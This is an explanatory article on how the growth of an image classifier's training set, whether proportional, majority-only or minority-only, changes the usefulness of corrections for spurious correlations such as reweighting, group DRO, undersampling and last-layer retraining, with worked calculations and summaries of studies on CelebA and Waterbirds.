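# How training-set size changes the effectiveness of methods that counter spurious correlations in image classifiers

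## What is a spurious correlation, and what does it mean for a training set to grow?

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. It learns from a training set, a collection of pictures that people have already labelled. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue in those pictures and the label that holds in the training set but may not hold where people later use the classifier. For example, networks that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the frame, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) call especially alarming in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Researchers have proposed many methods to correct such classifiers. How much these methods help may depend on the amount of training data, and "more data" can mean several things.

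Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built a small dataset for telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity faces. They added a watermark to the lower right corner of every photograph, with an opacity that could range from invisible to solid. The watermark was more than half opaque on 98% of the smiling faces and less than half opaque on 98% of the unsmiling ones. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on 800 of these pictures and used 200 more, with the same mix, to pick the best version of it.

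The chosen network labelled 94% of those 200 validation pictures correctly. On 19,400 new faces, where the watermark had no relation to the smile, it got 51.3% right, about the same as random guessing. Heatmaps of how much each part of a picture contributed to the output showed that the network failed because a solid watermark counted strongly towards "smiling", while for some faces the shape of the mouth made no difference.

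### Groups, and two ways of scoring them

The watermark's opacity is the confounder here, meaning the cue that is spuriously correlated with the label. The mouth is the core feature, the part of the image that determines the label. Two labels and two values of the confounder make four groups, which at 1,000 images have these sizes:

| | Faint watermark | Solid watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | 490 | 10 |
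| Smiling | 10 | 490 |

The groups of 490 are the majority groups. The groups of 10, where the watermark suggests the wrong label, are the minority groups. The number of training images in a minority group is its minority count. Other names for the same problem are "shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans", the latter after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

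Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use a stricter definition in *Spawrious*, a benchmark of dog breeds against misleading backgrounds. They require the correlation to be positive in training and negative at test. The smile classifier failed even though its test set only removed the correlation and did not reverse it. Lynch and colleagues also point out that relying on context is not always a fault, because people do it too. They consider it harmful when the cue alone is enough to trigger a label when the object is absent.

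Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network weights that minimise the average loss over the training images:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of images, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i and yᵢ is that image's label. Every image has the same weight, so in the smile task the two minority groups together have 2% of the total weight. A network can classify the other 98% of images correctly from the watermark alone and then memorise the few exceptions. Seven of the nine classifiers that Delzer and Bender trained this way on several tasks fitted every training image, including those in the minority groups. On new images, their accuracy in the worst group was between 1.0% and 42.1%.

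Overall accuracy conceals this whenever the validation images share the correlation. Write p for the share of images in which the cue matches the label. Overall accuracy is then

p × (majority accuracy) + (1 − p) × (minority accuracy)

and at p = 0.98 the minority term hardly registers. A classifier that used nothing but the watermark would score 98%. One that used nothing but the mouth, and was right 90% of the time in every group, would score 90% and lose the comparison. Choosing a model by validation accuracy therefore selects for the fault.

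Two other scores avoid the problem. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the mean of the four group accuracies, so each group counts equally. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of the four. The pure watermark classifier gets 50% on AGA and zero on WGA. On the validation set, the real classifier had 94% accuracy, an AGA of 48.0% and a WGA of zero. Together, these figures imply that it labelled 188 of the 196 majority images correctly and all four minority images wrongly.

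AGA and WGA can also move in opposite directions. In one of Delzer and Bender's hair-colour tests, a correction raised AGA from 72.7% to 73.1% while WGA fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. Both scores are less reliable when groups contain few images. If a minority group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

### From proportions to counts

The strength of the correlation follows from p. If the label and the cue each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, their product is +1 in the share p of images where they match and −1 in the rest. The average product is therefore p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This average is the correlation, because both variables have mean zero and variance one. A 98/2 split thus gives a correlation of 0.96. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes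 this setting as a "correlation parameter" of 0.96 and reports the same AGA of 51.3% for its uncorrected smile classifier.

The n(1 − p) mismatched images are split evenly between two minority groups, so each group has n(1 − p)/2 images. At p = 0.98, that is 10 images per group when n is 1,000, 100 when n is 10,000 and 1,000 when n is 100,000. Setting images aside for validation leaves fewer for training. In the smile task, the 800 training images included 8 from each minority group.

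The formula for the correlation applies only to symmetric groups. Delzer and Bender also made lopsided versions of four of their five tasks, including the smile task, in which one class divides evenly between the two cue values and the other divides 98 to 2. The groups then hold 25, 25, 49 and 1% of the images. The size of the correlation drops to about 0.55, but the one remaining minority group still has 10 images in 1,000. On the smile task, AGA was higher than in the symmetric version, at 59.4%, but the weaker correlation did not help the group with few images, and WGA was lower, at 1.0% against 7.3%.

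### Three ways to grow a training set

Starting from the same 1,000 images, a training set can grow in proportion, by majority images only, or by minority images only.

| Change | Total | Each majority group | Each minority group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 490 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Same proportions, tenfold | 10,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Same proportions, hundredfold | 100,000 | 49,000 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
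| Majority images only | 10,000 | 4,990 | 10 | 0.996 |
| Minority images only | 1,180 | 490 | 100 | 0.66 |

A training set grows in the same proportions when a laboratory keeps collecting data from the same source. The cue remains as reliable as before, but the exceptions to it become numerous in absolute terms. Bender and colleagues varied sample size in this way, holding the correlation at 0.96. This kind of growth matters most for whether a correction method remains useful.

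Adding only majority images tests whether easy examples that fit the spurious correlation do harm, and there is good reason to think they can. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) did the reverse on CelebA's hair-colour task, discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Large networks trained on the full set had worst-group errors above 60%, even with extra weight on the minority groups.

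Their explanation is based on memorisation. A network big enough to fit every training image can rely on the cue and memorise the minority images, or rely on the core feature and memorise the images that show it unclearly. In their linear model, the memorisation needed to rely on the cue rises with the number of minority images, while the memorisation needed to rely on the core feature rises with the size of the whole set. Adding majority images therefore increases only the memorisation needed to rely on the core feature.

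Adding only minority images is a way to learn how many exceptions someone would have to find in practice. This approach needs by far the fewest added images to reach a given minority count, because 180 minority images raise the count as much as 9,000 images did in the proportional case. But it also weakens the correlation, so an improvement could come from the larger count, the weaker correlation, or both.

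Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put the separate roles of group size and total size into a formula. They model the error in a group g as approximately

s × n_g^(−a) + t × n^(−b) + d

where n_g is the number of training images from that group, n is the total, and the rest are constants to be fitted. The s term is what the group's own images teach, the t term is what images of any kind teach, and d is the error that no amount of data removes. Proportional growth shrinks both of the terms that can shrink. Majority-only growth shrinks just the t term.

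The formula implies that majority images can never hurt a minority group. The CelebA result contradicts that for large networks, so the formula better suits groups that merely differ than groups that a confounder puts in conflict. It is also hard to fit. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that such power-law fits shifted considerably with small changes in the data, and used straight lines instead. They kept the dataset size fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. Accuracy on some groups did not change. For example, a chest X-ray model did as well on older patients when its fine-tuning data contained none of them. On skin images, leaving out one source lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10%. These groups differ in a single attribute, so the numbers do not transfer directly to groups defined by a combination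 of label and cue, but they suggest that the benefit of a given number of minority images varies by task.

Outside the laboratory, training sets rarely grow as cleanly as any row of the table describes. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained disease classifiers on X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second hospital and tested on both. WGA fell in 43% of the 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases. Diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others, and X-rays contain signs of where they were taken, so merging the data created a spurious correlation between hospital and diagnosis. When the researchers cut the merged set to the size of the original, the share of combinations in which WGA fell rose to 51%, because the extra images had been offsetting part of the harm.

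### Small, medium and large

It helps to have names for rough sizes. A small training set, below, is one of about a thousand images, a medium one has several thousand to tens of thousands, and a large one has a hundred thousand or more. The two most familiar benchmarks fall into different bands. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give these sizes for them, along with the results of ordinary training:

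| Benchmark | Training images | Smallest group | Overall test accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |

Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, is at the low end of medium. Its four groups have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. The cue matches the label in 95% of cases, so the formula gives 120 images for each minority group. The two minority groups do average 120, but one has only 56 because waterbirds are the rarer class. CelebA is large. Its label is blond or dark hair, and the confounder is gender.

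CelebA has 34 times as many images as Waterbirds, and its smallest group is 25 times as big, yet ordinary training does worse on that group than on the smallest group in Waterbirds. Comparing two benchmarks like these gives only weak evidence about the effect of training-set size, because almost everything else differs too. CelebA has one minority group instead of two, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that its four groups make up 44, 14, 41 and 1% of the data. Those shares imply a correlation of about 0.3 in magnitude, against 0.87 for Waterbirds. A cleaner test is to enlarge one dataset while keeping its group proportions fixed.

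### What counts as an advantage

Correction methods come in three broad families. Reweighting methods give rare groups larger weights in training or sample them more often. Suppression methods locate the confounder in the network's internal activations and remove it, or penalise the network for depending on it. Generation methods add counterexamples, which are images altered so that the confounder changes and the classifier's prediction flips while the correct label stays the same.

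A method's advantage is its group accuracy minus that of ordinary training, or of a named rival, when both are trained on the same images. Both accuracies must use the same score, either AGA or WGA. The advantage can shrink without the method getting worse, because ordinary training may have improved more.

The size of an advantage also depends on how well the baseline was tuned. In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, a reweighting method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds with standard settings, WGA was 60.0% for ordinary training and 76.9% for group DRO, an advantage of 16.9 points. When they stopped both early, the advantage on the same images grew to 79.3 points (6.7% against 86.0%), mostly because the baseline's WGA fell. With each method at its own best setting, the advantage was 26 points.

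## Does more data alone stop a classifier from using the confounder?

If classifiers trained in the ordinary way stopped relying on the confounder once they had enough images, correction methods would matter only for small datasets. Whether they stop depends on why they rely on it. Sometimes the confounder is the best predictor of the label in the training data, and more data of the same kind cannot change that. In other cases the core feature predicts the label better, but the network learns the confounder sooner and then memorises the images that contradict it. More data helps in some of these cases.

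### When the confounder is the better predictor

Suppose the confounder matches the label in 98% of images, as in the smile task, and the two labels are equally common. Suppose also that the core feature, as well as anyone can read it from the image, matches the label in 95% of images. This figure can be below 100% because some images are blurred or mislabelled. Finally, suppose that, given the label, errors in the confounder and the core feature are independent.

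Suppose the core feature is right in 95% of images and the confounder in 98%. Which one a classifier follows matters only when they disagree. Only the core feature is right in 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of images, and only the confounder is right in 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9%. The confounder is therefore right in 72% of disagreements, and the classifier with the highest overall accuracy follows it every time. If the core feature is 99% reliable instead, the two shares become 1.98% and 0.98%, and the best classifier follows the core feature.

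| Reliability of core feature | Confounder right when they disagree | Best classifier follows | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in minority groups | AGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72% | Confounder | 98% | 0% | 50% |
| 99% | 33% | Core feature | 99% | 99% | 99% |

This calculation does not depend on the number of training images. In the 95% case, a larger set only helps the network better estimate a rule that misclassifies every minority image. Minority accuracy could even fall as the set grows, if a network trained on few images follows the confounder less consistently than the best classifier does.

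Even in the 99% case, the confounder still affects the classifier's confidence, which matters to anyone who acts only on confident predictions. A calibrated classifier would assign its prediction a probability of 99.98% when the confounder and the intended feature agree, but only 67% when they disagree.

Under these assumptions, the best classifier follows either the confounder or the core feature, whichever is more reliable, so the way a training set grows can change which one it uses. Adding 9,000 majority images to the original 1,000 raises the confounder's reliability from 98% to 99.8%, and the best classifier no longer follows a core feature that is 99% reliable. Adding 180 minority images instead lowers the confounder's reliability to 83%, and the best classifier then follows even the 95% core feature. Growth in the same proportions leaves the confounder at 98%.

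Real pictures also vary in how clearly they show the core feature. Suppose this feature is 99.9% reliable in nine pictures out of ten and 91% reliable in the tenth, which is visibly blurred. Its average reliability is still 99%. The best classifier relies on the confounder for the blurred pictures, which raises its overall accuracy to 99.7% but means it gets only about 90% of minority images right. So even when the core feature is more reliable than the confounder on average, there can be a gap between groups that more images of the same kind will not close.

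*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ordinary training, in which relying on a spurious correlation can lower the loss on new data from the training distribution. In such a case, ordinary training works as intended, and the mistake is assuming that the training distribution represents the data the classifier will see in use.

### Why the network learns the confounder first

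Even when the core feature is fully reliable and the best classifier doesn't need the confounder, networks can still rely on the confounder. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple features before complicated ones. For example, the opacity of a watermark in a fixed corner is a much simpler feature than the shape of a mouth.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works out what happens at the very start of training in a simplified model. The model assigns one strength to the core signal and another to the confounder's. A majority image starts moving towards its correct label at a speed proportional to

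core strength + (2p − 1) × confounder strength

where p is again the share of images in which the confounder matches the label. For a minority image, the second term is subtracted. The factor 2p − 1 is the correlation, which is 0.96 at p = 0.98. Minority images therefore start out moving towards the wrong label whenever the confounder's signal is more than about 1.04 times as strong as the core signal. A bigger training set with the same proportions has the same p, and so the same bad start.

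Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed training further. They used strings of +1s and −1s rather than pictures, so they could control how hard each feature was to learn. In one version, the label was the product of ten of the values and the confounder was the product of four others. The confounder was easier to learn because it multiplied fewer values. They trained a small two-layer network on fresh examples throughout, which amounts to unlimited data.

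Once such a network has learned the confounder, it gives probability p to the label that the confounder suggests. Under the usual loss, each image pushes on the network's weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. That probability is 1 − p for a majority image and p for a minority image. Majority images make up a share p of the data and minority images a share 1 − p, so each kind contributes p(1 − p) to learning the core feature, or 2p(1 − p) together. Without a spurious correlation, p is one half and the total is also one half. The ratio of the two is

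4p(1 − p)

The core feature gets 36% of the learning signal it would otherwise get at p = 0.9, about 8% at p = 0.98 (roughly a thirteenfold slowdown), and about 4% at p = 0.99.

The measured slowdown was more abrupt than this formula suggests. The time needed to learn the core feature barely changed until p reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suspect two further effects: the confounder's signal starts out stronger than the core feature's only above a certain correlation, and the part of the network that has learned the confounder is harder to undo when p is high. Simpler confounders delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a confounder nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay.

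With fresh data, the network learned the core feature slowly but eventually fitted it perfectly, even at p = 0.99. On fixed training sets, it often did not. With 20,000 examples, the network had learned little of the core feature by the end of many runs, and with 40,000, its final performance was much worse when p was high. The researchers saw related behaviour in composite pictures, which pair a truck or a car with a second image that serves as the confounder. The harder the second image was to classify, the less it harmed final performance.

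This is good evidence that more data of the same kind can be enough when the core feature is fully reliable, but weaker evidence of how much data a real task would need. In the runs with 20,000 examples, each input had 20 values, so only about a million inputs were possible and the training set contained up to 2% of them. Any collection of photographs contains a far smaller share of all possible photographs.

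The network kept its weights on the confounder even after it had learned the core feature, especially at high p. This happens because giving some weight to a cue that is usually right still slightly lowers the average loss, as long as the network's predictions from the core feature are less than completely certain. Good minority accuracy therefore does not prove that a network does not use the confounder.

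### Memorising the exceptions

With a fixed training set, the network can also handle minority images by memorising details unique to each one. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect with a simple classification task in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. The inputs contained a core feature, a confounder that matched the label 90% of the time, and, in one version, random noise unique to each example. The researchers scaled up the confounder fivefold so that the model would learn it faster.

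Without the noise, the model first learned the confounder and got the majority examples right. The remaining errors were all on minority examples, and the model could remove them only by shifting towards the core feature. It did so, and then classified new examples correctly in every group. With the noise, the model fitted each minority example through its unique details. This brought the training loss to zero, so training no longer pushed the model towards the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

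Their theorem extends this to a linear model as the number of training images grows without limit, for any p above 0.501. If the inputs have no unique details, the model ends up using only the core feature. If they do, its prediction on a new image almost certainly follows the confounder. It fits every training image in both cases. The result assumes that the model can keep memorising as the data grows, which a model with a fixed number of parameters cannot do forever. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that more data alone is not enough for networks that stay large relative to their training sets.

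Trained image classifiers show signs of the same split. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied one fixed disturbance to a fully trained network's training images and counted how often its predictions changed. They changed far more often for images that contradict the confounder than for images that agree with it, as one would expect if the network handles the majority with a shared rule but fits each minority image separately, in a way that is easily disrupted. Kumar then used the changed predictions to choose images for rebalancing the training data. This raised WGA on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels, so the images whose predictions changed must have included many from the minority.

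### The cost of memorising, and the size of the network

If memorisation is the problem, larger networks might do worse, since they can memorise more. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study of overparameterisation, which means using networks much larger than needed to fit every training image. They varied the size of the model while giving the minority groups extra weight, so that all four groups counted equally in training.

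On CelebA, widening a ten-layer network in steps from width 1 to 96 raised its worst-group test error from 25.6% at the narrowest width to more than 60% at the widest. On Waterbirds, linear classifiers were trained on between 1 and 10,000 random features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models large enough to fit every training image had errors of 42.4% or more. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets.

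A small model cannot memorise the minority images, so giving them extra weight during training forces it to use the core feature. A large model can fit every image in several ways, and a bias built into training determines which one it learns. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, training settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters among all those that fit every image. Memorising an image increases that sum, so training favours the solution that memorises less.

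This puts numbers on the trade-off already described, between memorising the minority images and memorising the images that show the core feature unclearly. Among the solutions that use the confounder and not the core feature, there is one whose squared size is at most

A + B × (number of minority images)

Any solution that uses the core feature and not the confounder has a squared size of at least

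C × (number of all images)

where A, B and C are positive constants. When minority images are a small enough share of the total, the confounder gives the smaller solution.

If a dataset grows in the same proportions, ten times the data makes both solutions about ten times as demanding, so the model still learns the same one, as long as it can still fit every training image. The formal result requires at least 100 minority images that make up no more than one in 2,001 of the training set, which must therefore contain at least 200,100 images. Under these conditions, a large enough linear model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

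The argument is weaker for tasks where the core feature is clear, because that theorem assumes a noisy one that on its own gives the right label at most 84% of the time. A model could use a perfectly clear core feature without memorising anything. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a core feature might be clear but complicated, as the shape of a mouth arguably is, and leave that case to future work.

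Their simulations used 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, and again weighted the groups equally. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when the groups were balanced, or when the confounder was noisy enough compared with the core feature.

Ordinary training on the same examples did badly at every model size, with worst-group errors above 48%. The data distribution can explain this without memorisation. The core feature gives the right label about 84% of the time, while the confounder matches the label 90% of the time. Even the classifier with the best average accuracy on that distribution would misclassify about 54% of minority examples. This is the same cause of failure as in the worked example, so more data in the same proportions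 would not have fixed it. Model size determined the outcome only when the groups were weighted equally, which removed that cause.

The same holds for the photographs, where ordinary training gave a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at all sizes. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary training on several families of image and language networks, varying both depth and width. Larger networks did not do worse on the worst group in any of their settings, and on some tasks larger pretrained ones did better. The 2020 finding is therefore chiefly a warning about reweighting methods, because it applies to networks trained with extra weight on minority groups. It does not show that bigger networks in general rely more on confounders.

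### What happens when researchers vary the data

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) used clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster's position depended on both the label and a confounder. They kept the total number of points fixed and varied how many came from a source in which the label and the confounder were unrelated. When a straight line could separate the labels perfectly, ordinary training performed well until about 99% of the points came from the confounded source. So even when the spurious correlation is strong, a few examples that break it are enough to prevent failure if the core feature is clear and as simple as the confounder.

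They made the task harder in two ways, this time with a resampling scheme that kept the two sources in separate batches. One version had a complicated true boundary between the labels, and the other had overlapping clusters, so no boundary could separate the labels perfectly. Adding points from the unconfounded source reduced the loss of accuracy in both. Larger networks were more robust when the boundary was complicated, but less robust when the clusters overlapped and exceptions were scarce. The result for overlapping clusters fits the memorisation argument, since the overlap makes the core feature unclear. The result for the complicated boundary suggests that a network can also rely on the confounder because it is too small to represent the core feature.

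A classifier can also learn a confounder that appears in only a few images of a large training set. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used datasets with ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They added a pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a handful of training images from one class. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than ten percentage points. For the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked training images were enough to raise this count significantly. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

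This is consistent with the finding that a few exceptions can be enough to prevent reliance, because the pattern never appeared with any other class. The 50,000 or so images without the pattern contained no evidence against it, and adding more of them would not have changed that. For a rare artefact, the useful count is the number of images in which it appears with another class, regardless of the dataset's total size.

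To estimate how quickly a group's accuracy improves as its own count rises, Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula, with one term for the group's size and one for the total, to several datasets. In one task, a network had to tell things that fly from things that move on land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. The term for the total was practically zero for both groups, so nearly all the improvement came from a group's own images. The fitted exponents for group size were 0.47 and 0.54, which means that ten times as many images from a group cut its error to about a third. On skin images, the exponent for patients aged 55 or over was only 0.20, so ten times as many images from that group would still leave 63% of the error (here a measure of how often the model ranks a benign case above a malignant one). For younger patients, images of the older group also helped.

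These rates are at best a rough guide for minority groups that run against a spurious correlation. In the flying task, the researchers balanced the labels within each group, so there was no spurious correlation between the label and whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle. The fits also start at 500 images per group for that task and 200 for the skin images, so they don't cover the range of 10 to 100 images where the minority groups of a small confounded dataset fall.

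Alloula and colleagues investigated why some groups respond to their share of the data and others do not. In their experiments, the slope of accuracy against a group's share ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means a gain of 14 percentage points as the share rises from 0% to 100%. The slopes correlated with how far apart the groups lay in the starting model's internal representation. Three common explanations that they tested did not predict the slopes consistently: that a group responds if it was rare in the data used for earlier training, if the starting model did badly on it, or if its labels were unbalanced.

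They support this with a proof for the case where only the last layer of the network changes. If the earlier layers represent images with the same label almost identically across groups, changing the mix of groups cannot much affect accuracy in either group. This seems to be true of older and younger patients in chest X-rays, which would explain why leaving out older patients did no harm there. Images that differ in a watermark or a coloured background are probably represented very differently, because a network's internal representation separates cues that the network picks up easily. The flat results for age are therefore no reason to think that a classifier with a strong confounder can do without minority images.

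## How many minority images do reweighting and resampling methods need?

Reweighting and resampling methods change how much each training image counts but add no images, so a classifier can learn about the minority groups only from the minority images already in the training set. How many it needs depends largely on how much of the network is trained on them. On Waterbirds, about 125 images per group were enough to refit the last layer of a network, but far too few to train a whole network from scratch.

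### Undersampling, Group DRO and DFR

Undersampling keeps every image from the smallest group, draws the same number at random from each of the other groups, and discards the rest. Ordinary training on what remains then minimises

(1/4m) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where m is the size of the smallest group and the sum runs over the 4m remaining images. In this set the confounder no longer predicts the label. In the smile task, undersampling would keep 40 images out of 1,000, or 4,000 out of 100,000.

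Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the images and looks for the network that does best on its own worst group. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, it minimises the largest value, across the groups g, of

(average loss in g) + C/√n_g

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g, and C is a constant that the user sets. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute each group's current loss and add C/√n_g to it.
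2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × that sum), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

A group whose loss stays high gains weight gradually. Without C, and with a step size of 0.01, the weight of a group with a loss of 2 grows by a factor of about 6.7 over 100 steps relative to the weight of a group with a loss of 0.1. Delzer and Bender explain that training only on the current worst group would be less stable.

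A small group's training loss is a poor guide to its test loss, and the term C/√n_g compensates for this. With the smile task's 800 training images, it adds 0.35C to the loss of a minority group of 8 images and 0.05C to that of a majority group of 392. With a hundred times as many images in each group, it adds 0.035C and 0.005C, so the same C has much less effect in a large training set.

Group DRO also needs strong weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) or early stopping. Otherwise a large network can memorise the minority images, and every group's training loss falls close to zero even though the network still relies on the confounder.

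Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, starts with ordinary training on all the data. It then discards the network's last layer and fits a new one on a small group-balanced set. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each image x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. The new layer minimises

(1/4m) × Σ loss(w·h(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ × Σ |wⱼ|

over the weights w and the constant b, where m is now the number of balanced images per group. This is logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit ten times, with different random draws from the larger groups, and average the results. This makes use of more majority images, but the smallest group contributes the same images every time. On CelebA, a single fit gave a WGA of 85%, and the average of three gave 88.6%.

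The balanced images should preferably be ones that the network did not train on. Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data in two ways. WGA on CelebA was 80.7% when the earlier layers had also trained on the minority images, and 89.0% when the researchers used those images only to train the last layer. They explain that a network represents an image it has trained on differently from a new image of the same group, so the new last layer learns from features unlike those it will receive in use. On Waterbirds the choice made almost no difference (90.2% against 89.9%).

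### Why the minority count sets the limit

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) asked how well any method could do with a given number of minority images. In their model, each input x is a single number between 0 and 1. The training set has n_maj majority and n_min minority examples, and the method knows which group each example belongs to. Half the test examples are drawn from each group.

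One version of the problem makes only two assumptions. First, the two groups differ in how common each input is, but a given input has the same probability of each label in both. Second, that probability differs between two inputs by at most the distance between them, a smoothness condition known as Lipschitz continuity.

Chatterji and colleagues measure excess risk, which is the error above that of the best possible classifier. For each method they consider the distribution on which it does worst, and then ask how small the best method can make that worst case. The answer, called the minimax excess risk, is at least

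1 / (200 × [(2 − τ) × n_min + τ × n_maj]^(1/3))

Here τ is the overlap between the groups, which is 0 if they share no inputs and 1 if their inputs have the same distribution. When τ is 0, n_maj drops out of the formula because the majority examples come from a different part of the input range. However many there are, they give no information about the labels where the minority examples lie.

In another version of the problem, one label is rarer than the other, and the smoothness condition applies to the distribution of inputs within each label. The bound is then 1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)), regardless of the overlap. A classifier chooses a label by comparing how common the input is under each one, and even unlimited data on the more common label shows only how common the input is under that label.

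Undersampling achieves the same rate. Chatterji and colleagues discard the excess majority examples, divide the range into a number of bins proportional to the cube root of n_min, and predict the more frequent label in each bin. The excess risk of this classifier is at most a constant times n_min^(−1/3), so eight times as many minority examples halve the bound. No method can improve on that rate when one label is rarer, or when the groups barely overlap.

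Majority examples start to help once the overlap exceeds roughly n_min/n_maj. In a set of 1,000 with a 98/2 split, that is about 2%. The bound then behaves as follows:

| Overlap τ | (2 − τ) × 20 + τ × 980 | Bound, compared with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 136 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 520 | 43% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 34% |

When the confounder is plainly visible, the overlap between majority and minority groups is close to zero, because hardly any image could belong to both. On these assumptions alone, majority images would be almost useless for the minority groups.

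The bound is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size. With 8 minority examples, the version for a rare label only guarantees an excess error of at least 0.08 percentage points. The cube root also applies only when the input is a single number. For an input of d numbers, the usual exponent in problems of this kind is 1/(d + 2), so ten times as many minority examples would cut the bound to 46% of its value when the input is one number, but only to 83% when it is ten numbers. A small colour photograph has tens of thousands of pixel values, yet networks do learn from such photographs, so real images must have structure that the worst case lacks. For instance, a smile looks much the same whatever the watermark. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to exploit such structure to do clearly better than undersampling.

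Their experiment with real images supports focusing on the number of minority images. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and trained networks on 80% of them, with extra weight on the dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cats raised it little or not at all and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio did less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. Group DRO gave similar results. The experiment tests the idea in a simpler setting, because dogs were a rare label rather than a group that contradicts a confounder.

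### Why discarding majority images can help

The minimax result explains why undersampling loses little by discarding majority images, but not why training on an undersampled set can do better than training on the full set. This happened on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on outliers.

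When a straight line can separate the training data perfectly, ordinary training of a linear classifier with the usual loss converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the line as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Only the points in each class closest to the other class determine where this boundary lies, and a larger group tends to have more extreme outliers.

In their two-dimensional model, one axis is the core feature and the other is the confounder. All four groups have the same shape, and each label has a large majority group and a small minority group. If the shape is a bell curve, the largest value in a group grows slowly with the number of points. The averages, in standard deviations from the group's centre, are:

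| Training set | Group sizes | Majority outlier | Minority outlier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 and 10 | 3.03 | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| 10,000, same proportions | 4,900 and 100 | 3.67 | 2.51 | 1.16 |
| 100,000, same proportions | 49,000 and 1,000 | 4.22 | 3.24 | 0.98 |
| 10,000, majority images added | 4,990 and 10 | 3.68 | 1.54 | 2.14 |

When the gap is larger than the distance between the majority and minority centres, the majority points of a label surround its minority points. The minority points then no longer affect the boundary, so it relies partly on the confounder. The theorem assumes a gap this large, apart from small terms for random variation. Undersampling makes the groups the same size, so their outliers reach equally far and the minority points affect the boundary again. Under the theorem's conditions, this gives a lower worst-group error with high probability.

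If the data in each group falls within fixed limits, as in a uniform distribution, extra points do not extend the group beyond them. With enough data in every group, ordinary training then converges to a decision boundary based only on the core feature, and discarding data does not help.

The table also implies that if the centres are 1.3 standard deviations apart, the majority surrounds the minority at 1,000 images but not at 10,000 in the same proportions. Adding only majority images widens the gap instead. Proportional growth helps only if the labels remain perfectly separable, which with bell curves requires the core feature to get stronger as the data grows. In the linear model of the 2020 study, by contrast, growth in the same proportions does not weaken the preference for the confounder.

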